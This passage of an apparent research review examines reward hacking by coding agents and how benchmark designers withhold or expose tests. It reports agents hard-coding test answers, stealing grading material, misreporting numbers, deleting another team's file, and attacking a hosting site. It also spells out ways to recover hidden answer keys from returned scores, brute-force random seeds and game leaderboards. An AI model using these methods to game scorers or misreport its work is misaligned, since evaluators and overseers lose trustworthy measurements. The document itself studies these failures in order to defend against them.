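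Nine of the problems had unfair tests. In one, the task is to find any pair of whole numbers that meets certain conditions. For the input 1, any pair whose second number is 1 meets them, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1, where the first number looks like a date. An agent that solves the problem correctly will almost certainly give a different pair and fail.

| Agent | Wrote test answers into its program, 145 fair problems | Wrote test answers into its program, 9 unfair problems |
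|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast is large. The agents copied answers mostly when the tests required something they couldn't work out from the problem. Hiding all of the tests would have prevented this copying, but the agents would still have failed the unfair problems, however well they understood them.

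In three runs, Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden cases using a rule of thumb that doesn't solve the problem in general but works on that problem's badly chosen tests. The researchers had picked the hidden cases at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so both sets had the same weaknesses. Withholding part of a test suite protects the withheld answers but doesn't hide weaknesses that run through the whole suite.

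The hidden cases also raised false alarms. In four runs, an honest program passed the visible cases but failed a single hidden one because it was too slow or missed an unusual input. Gabor and colleagues found that model judges reading the code detected reward hacking better than hidden cases did, and that using hidden cases alongside the judges improved detection only a little.

### Scorer flaws and implied criteria

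The experiments support distinguishing a particular scorer's flaws from the criteria that the specification already implies. An agent normally has to know something about that scorer to exploit a flaw, such as a wrong expected answer or a missing check, but it can work out the implied criteria by reading the request carefully. Hiding the tests for the sorting function makes a table of stored answers useless, though the agent can still make sure that lists come out sorted.

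*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on implied criteria. The researchers used the histories of 140 Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 requests each, with each chain retracing changes the developers had made. A model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added at that point, which the agents could not see. Models from three families then compared the request with the tests, and the researchers had it rewritten until all three accepted the wording. The requests therefore stated or implied nearly everything the hidden tests would check.

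When agents started each request from the developers' own code, they completed about 95% of the requests on average without seeing the hidden tests. There is little sign that they did this by building an accurate substitute scorer. The agents regarded a request as finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When models reviewed finished programs and could write and run their own tests, they judged only 53% of the programs correctly. That figure probably understates their general ability, because an agent had already submitted every faulty program in the review as finished. Still, most of the agents' success seems to have come from understanding the request.

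Unnoticed mistakes did more harm when requests built on one another. The same agents completed only 51% of whole chains of requests when working on their own code. After a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often.

### What visible tests tell an honest agent

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much honest agents gain from seeing some of the tests. They ran one experiment twice, first with the project containing the developers' tests for requests that the agent or the developers had already completed, and then with those tests hidden. The new tests for the current request were hidden both times.

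Two models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, had clean runs in both versions, and the visible tests raised their success rates by 4 to 5 percentage points. Both models already completed more than 90% of requests when the tests were hidden, so the gain eliminated a large share of their remaining failures. The gain was about the same whether people or the agent had written the existing code.

The researchers give two reasons for it. An agent could run the old tests to check that it hadn't broken behaviour that had to keep working. The old tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request's tests depended on. For example, if a hidden test calls a function "sort_scores" and the request doesn't give a name, an agent that names it "order_scores" fails the test even though it has done nothing wrong.

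The specification doesn't imply a convention of this sort, and a dishonest agent couldn't exploit it, so hiding it lowers honest agents' scores without adding any protection. This may explain part of the drop that Zhong and colleagues saw on unaltered tasks when they hid the tests. Designers can avoid this by stating the conventions in the request and withholding only the test inputs and expected outputs.

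### Implied criteria that agents failed to meet

An agent may also fail to meet criteria that it could have worked out. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues wrote hidden tests that add no requirements to the specification but combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification included a warning about such use, so the agents could have written similar queries themselves.

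Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The database had separate code for each feature, and these pieces could not pass information to one another.

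Deliberate exploits were rare. One was the lookup table used in place of a compiler, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. This exploit depended on knowing the test inputs, so hiding all of the tests would have prevented it.

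The worst gaps grew with task size. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, mainly because they passed more hidden tests, so they seem to meet more of the implied criteria without seeing the tests for them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents extra visible tests that combined features and were about as difficult as the hidden ones. An agent that had built a very good substitute scorer would be in a similar position. The extra tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required conflicting changes to tightly connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

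This result limits the fourth premise. A good substitute helps an agent that can do the work but hasn't noticed what is missing. If the agent can't do the work, even tests very similar to the hidden ones won't help it much, and withholding the originals has little effect on its results.

### Agents that went looking for the real scorer

In several incidents, agents tried to get hold of the hidden scorer or its answers instead of building a substitute. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects examples from that year:

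- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, often by trying to take the grading material from the testing software.
- Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking when it did web research tasks from BrowseComp. It then recovered the answers from the internet in two runs and failed to do so in sixteen.
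- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
- In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test they had been set.

In many runs of one METR task from 2025, the agent wrongly assumed that its files contained the answers to a set of contest problems and wrote code to read them.

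These cases partly support the third premise, because the agents acted on the belief that a hidden scorer or answer key existed. But stealing a scorer is different from reconstructing one, and the remedy for stealing is access control. Rogero also warns that when a designer blocks one route, agents often try another.

The cases don't show how often agents build substitutes for hidden tests, because investigators were looking for theft and tampering, which leave recognisable traces. Writing a test to predict a hidden one looks the same as checking work carefully, and often an agent is doing both.

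### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated much less often than some of their rivals in a recent independent test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeated each variant five times, and published the results on December 1. Faisal (2026) describes them in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives figures for more of the models.

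| Model | Reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In the environments that peralice's group built to catch cheating, Claude Opus 5.5's rate was about seven times as high, so none of these figures describes a model's general tendency to cheat. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition that covers crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one of its examples, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

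Earlier results from the same year were worse. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in AISI's cybersecurity tests had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on its software tasks with the same setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% a few months later suggests rapid improvement, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

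It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, except among Claude models, while Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups measured different things. Zhong and colleagues used deliberately wrong tests, which take some skill to get past, so stronger models can succeed more often. The gap in Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench comes mostly from incomplete software, which stronger models produce less often.

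These tests give agents opportunities to cheat that may be rare in ordinary work. Rogero also cites a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that misrepresented their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

Low cheating rates can also depend on how closely researchers look. Claude Fable 5.2's rate was near zero in almost all the environments peralice used. Where the grader reported cheating, peralice at first suspected false alarms because the model's explanations of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported some of the numbers in its code, and that the difference materially changed what the solution did.

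## What a system cannot reconstruct, and what returned scores reveal

A substitute scorer can only be as specific as the evidence behind it. If two sets of grading criteria both fit everything a system has seen, even a more capable system can't tell from that evidence which one applies. This objection challenges the first two premises of the argument against withholding.

### Two ways to round 2.5

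Suppose a shop asks for a function that rounds prices to the nearest whole pound. 2.3 becomes 2 and 2.7 becomes 3, but 2.5 is halfway. Many people learn at school to round halves up, which gives 3. Python's built-in function rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 2. The request's only example, in which 3.5 becomes 4, fits both conventions. A hidden test requires 2.5 to become 3.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows what the system can learn from the example:

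odds of "half up" after the example = odds before × (chance of the example under "half up" ÷ chance of the example under "half to even")

Both conventions are certain to produce the example, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If 70% of the people who write such tests round halves up, the system should too, and it will fail 30% of the time. A more capable system might estimate the 70% more accurately, but it would fail just as often. If the hidden tests depended on ten unrelated choices like this, the system would get all ten right only about 3% of the time.

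Real specifications leave similar gaps. In *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents build the server side of a web application. In the paper's example, a service asked to delete a record that doesn't exist could reasonably return either 404 ("not found") or 204 (success). While the researchers were building the benchmark, a reviewing model rejected 113 proposed tests, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification didn't settle.

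So the objection is sound. But a test that accepts only one of two equally good conventions, such as one that requires an unstated function name, mainly penalises honest systems, and a careful designer would remove it. The objection matters more when the undetermined criterion is something a person cares about.

### Why verdicts don't settle what a judge wants

One graded example with a price of 2.50 would settle the rounding question. But even unlimited examples may not show what a judge is trying to reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar general result about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

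They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows π perfectly can't rule out any R, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. At least three absurd explanations therefore fit anyone's behaviour:

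- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always picks the best action.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help, because each absurd explanation is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. The observer needs an extra assumption that behaviour alone can't supply, such as that people are usually right about certain kinds of choice. Critics object that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe.

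For withheld scorers, the result limits what a system can learn about a judge's aims more than about the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge passes a fluent report of a booking that never went through. The judge may value fluency, or it may value real bookings and have made a mistake. A system that only needs to predict this judge can ignore the difference. But if the designer gives the judge access to the booking system, the two explanations predict different verdicts, and the system can't tell from the old verdicts which explanation is right.

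*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. For example, if no price ends in exactly 50 pence, the system doesn't need to know how the shop rounds 50 pence.

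### Information the system doesn't have

A system can understand a task well and still be unable to infer a client's unstated preference. For example, a client may want a report to lead with costs because of an argument at last month's board meeting. The system can guess what most clients want, but to learn what this one wants, it has to ask or see other evidence, such as the client's earlier reports.

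The outcome of an event that hasn't happened is hidden from everyone, including the system. If the chance of rain on Friday is 70%, the best possible forecast is 70%, and knowing exactly how the scorer will grade forecasts doesn't improve it. After Friday the outcome is known, so a designer who reuses the question must make sure the system can't look up the answer.

A system may also be unable to take a measurement that the scorer relies on, such as the power output of a newly built solar cell. It can simulate the cell, but its substitute scorer will only be as good as the simulation. Grading with real measurements gives strong protection against reconstruction, though somebody has to build and measure the cell.

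### Random draws of test cases

Designers can also keep the particular test cases private by drawing them at random. Suppose that a script generates 100 lists to test a sorting function, and the system knows how the script works but not which lists it produced. The system can't store the 100 answers, so it has to write a program that handles nearly any list the script might produce. If the program fails on a fraction q of those lists, its chance of passing n independent tests is

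(1 − q)^n

A program that fails on 5% of lists passes 20 tests 36% of the time and 100 tests 0.6% of the time.

A system that knows the script can generate its own lists and use them to build an excellent substitute scorer. This is harmless if the generated lists resemble those users will sort, because a program that does well across the generated lists will also work for users.

A difference between the lists and real ones is harmful if a program can exploit it. Suppose the script never repeats a number within a list. A program that deletes repeated numbers before sorting would pass every suite the script could generate but would lose users' data.

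*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task about working out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by relying on this order, although the task was meant to require inferring the direction of cause from the data. Testing on new datasets from the same generator would not have lowered the score, but shuffling the order of the variables would have removed the clue.

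The draw must also be unpredictable. In another of their tests, the random-number generator started from a seed that the agent could find by trying about 200,000 candidates. With the seed, the agent could reproduce the supposedly random environment, and it scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine solution. Even if the seed stays hidden, reusing it can let an agent fit its solution to a single draw. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, describes an early version of a walking-robot task that graded every submission on the same simulated run. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that run but averaged about 12 over 100 others.

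### Recovering an answer key from total scores

So far the system has learned nothing from the scorer while working, but returned scores can quickly reveal private information. Suppose a hidden key contains 20 yes-or-no answers, and the scorer reports how many of a submission's answers are correct.

1. The system answers "no" to every question and notes the score.
2. It changes only the first answer to "yes". If the score rises by one, the correct answer is "yes", and if the score falls by one, the correct answer is "no".
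3. It changes the first answer back and does the same for each of the other questions.

After 21 submissions, the system knows the whole answer key without having read any of the questions. It can skip the last submission, because the first score shows how many answers in the key are "no".

The number of submissions required depends heavily on what the scorer returns.

| What the scorer returns | Submissions needed to find the key |
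|---|---|
| A mark for each answer | 1 |
| The total score | 20 at most |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 10 | Fewer than 30 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 20 | About 524,000 on average |

With a pass mark of 10, the system can learn almost as much from pass/fail results as from total scores. It first finds two submissions that differ in one answer, one that passes and one that fails. The passing submission has exactly 10 correct answers, so changing any one of its answers makes it fail only if that answer was correct. With a pass mark of 20, a failure rules out only one of about a million possible answer keys.

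An agent exploited detailed feedback while ByteDance Seed was developing EdgeBench. The task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the scorer returned the size of the error on each hidden case. The agent treated these errors as equations and solved them for the hidden targets, using more than 400 submissions. Its table of answers scored 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

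A competitor can exploit scores even when the key is too long to recover in full. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where entrants predict hidden labels and see their score after each attempt. The attacker submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept submission agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. If 4,000 labels count towards the public score, an entry built this way from 1,000 random submissions would score roughly 61%. It would still be right only half the time on labels that don't count towards that score.

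### The reusable holdout

Someone can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who tries to predict random labels from 10,000 random attributes, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst selects attributes that correlate with the labels in both the training data and a separate holdout set, then combines 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scores over 63% on the same holdout set.

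Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. Each time the analyst asks how well something performs, it compares the average result on the training data with the average on the holdout data.

- If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout data agree.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
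- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't locate it exactly. For a coding agent, the visible tests could serve as the training data and the hidden tests as the holdout set, provided both came from the same distribution.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true average across the distribution until the budget runs out. Leaving out minor factors, the number of holdout cases this requires grows in proportion to

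√B × log(m) / τ²

where m is the number of questions and B is the budget. Raising m from a thousand to a million less than doubles the number of cases required, so honest questions cost little. Questions that expose overfitting cost much more, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as the method's main limit, since n cases can handle only about n² such questions.

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits the number of yeses. With 100 questions and at most three yeses, fewer than 170,000 different histories of answers are possible before the last question, so the answers give the analyst little information to exploit. If any question chosen in advance had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly getting a yes, an analyst who adapted each question to the earlier answers would have at most about a one-in-6,000 chance of getting a wrong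 yes on the last one.

These methods can't supply accurate answers indefinitely. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and bases each question on earlier answers. A capable system that has worked out how a designer generates tests could be such an adversary. The guarantee also only relates the hidden cases to the distribution they came from, so it wouldn't catch the sorting program that deletes repeated numbers.

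### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid the n² limit by requiring an accurate score only for each entrant's best submission so far, which is all a competition needs. Their mechanism, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. On the 20-answer key, a margin of two correct answers would make it useless to change one answer at a time, although a system could still learn something by changing several together.

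Suppose that an entrant makes k submissions against n hidden labels. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random labels can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder keeps the error in the best score below a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

so more submissions add very little. The guarantee holds because an entrant can beat a score by a fixed margin only a limited number of times before reaching the maximum, and every other reply merely repeats an earlier score. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can keep the error below the order of √(log(k)/n) in every case.

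At realistic sizes, the proved limit on error is loose. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations of the attack, a version that chose its own margins did much better, with errors about as small as chance alone would produce. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings barely changed, so the protection did little harm to honest entrants. The competition had shown little overfitting even without it.

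An attacker can weaken this protection by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. A developer who submits through many copies of an agent could gain the same advantage unless the designer counts all those submissions together.

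### A pass or fail on request

Guo and colleagues tested what an agent can do with very coarse feedback. Each of BackendForge's 56 tasks provides a written specification and a formal list of the requests the service must handle. The hidden suites contain 7,890 tests, about 140 per task, and a service must pass all of its tests to succeed. Without feedback from these tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 28.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on 17.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 3.6%.

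The researchers then let DeepSeek V4 Pro request a verdict while it worked, from a tool that ran the hidden tests. The tool returned only a pass or a fail and, after a failure, the stage at which the service had failed (building, starting up or testing). DeepSeek succeeded on 7 tasks instead of 2, including both of its original successes. With so few tasks, though, a change this one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. DeepSeek may have worked longer after a failed check, which could account for some of the gain.

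It still failed 49 tasks. On one of them, it received nine failures, ran out of ideas and submitted the service anyway, although it could have requested more verdicts. From a failure at the testing stage, the agent could learn only that at least one of many tests had failed. Much like the feedback from the answer key with a pass mark of 20, this showed that the agent had more work to do but gave it almost no help in finding the fault.

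Coarse feedback does not help if the agent can read the tests. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks and found a task whose hidden tests and official solution were both in the agent's working environment. The agent read them and submitted the official solution. Hidden tests and solutions must therefore be kept out of that environment, as they are in the Continual Learning Exam.

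### What each remedy costs

A designer can easily allow fewer submissions. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes an EdgeBench geophysics task whose judge accepts one submission every 36 minutes, or about 20 in a 12-hour run. Two other tasks in that study return no score until the deadline. But 20 submissions would still be enough to recover the 20-answer key from total scores, so the limit should depend on how much an agent can learn from each reply. A limit hurts honest agents most when the scorer relies on measurements they can't make, because they have no other way to find their mistakes. If they have a good substitute for the scorer, the limit hurts them less, but it also does less to stop an agent from searching for a high score.

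Coarser feedback lets the designer allow more submissions, but makes each one less useful for finding faults. A list of named test results helps an honest programmer far more than a bare "fail", though agents given such a list while rebuilding a web table sometimes neglected whatever the tests didn't cover. The Ladder's margin also hides real improvements too small to clear it. An agent that makes steady progress in small steps might see the same score for hours and abandon a good approach.

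Fresh tests make answers recovered from an old suite useless. If a script generates the tests, drawing new ones takes almost no effort, but they repeat any flaw in the script. Writing new kinds of test takes much more work, because someone must also check that the specification supports each one. In BackendForge, a reviewing model did this. Fresh draws also make scores noisier. In an EdgeBench task based on the game NetHack, an agent deliberately made its results more variable and submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484, so a designer who counts only the best result rewards luck. Averaging over many draws corrects this, but takes more computing.

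None of these measures stops a system from searching against its own substitute. A smaller search budget does, whether the designer limits running time, tokens or the number of candidates, but it also cuts into honest work. In *EdgeBench*, average scores rose with working time t along the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the highest attainable score, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. If β were 1 and t_mid were 4 hours, cutting a run from 12 hours to 4 would lower the score from 75% of the maximum to 50%. The agents in that study could usually consult the real scorer, so the loss might be smaller for a system that has only a poor substitute and gains little from further search. A designer can enforce such a limit only on systems that it runs itself. When outside developers submit finished work, they can search for as long as they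 can afford to.
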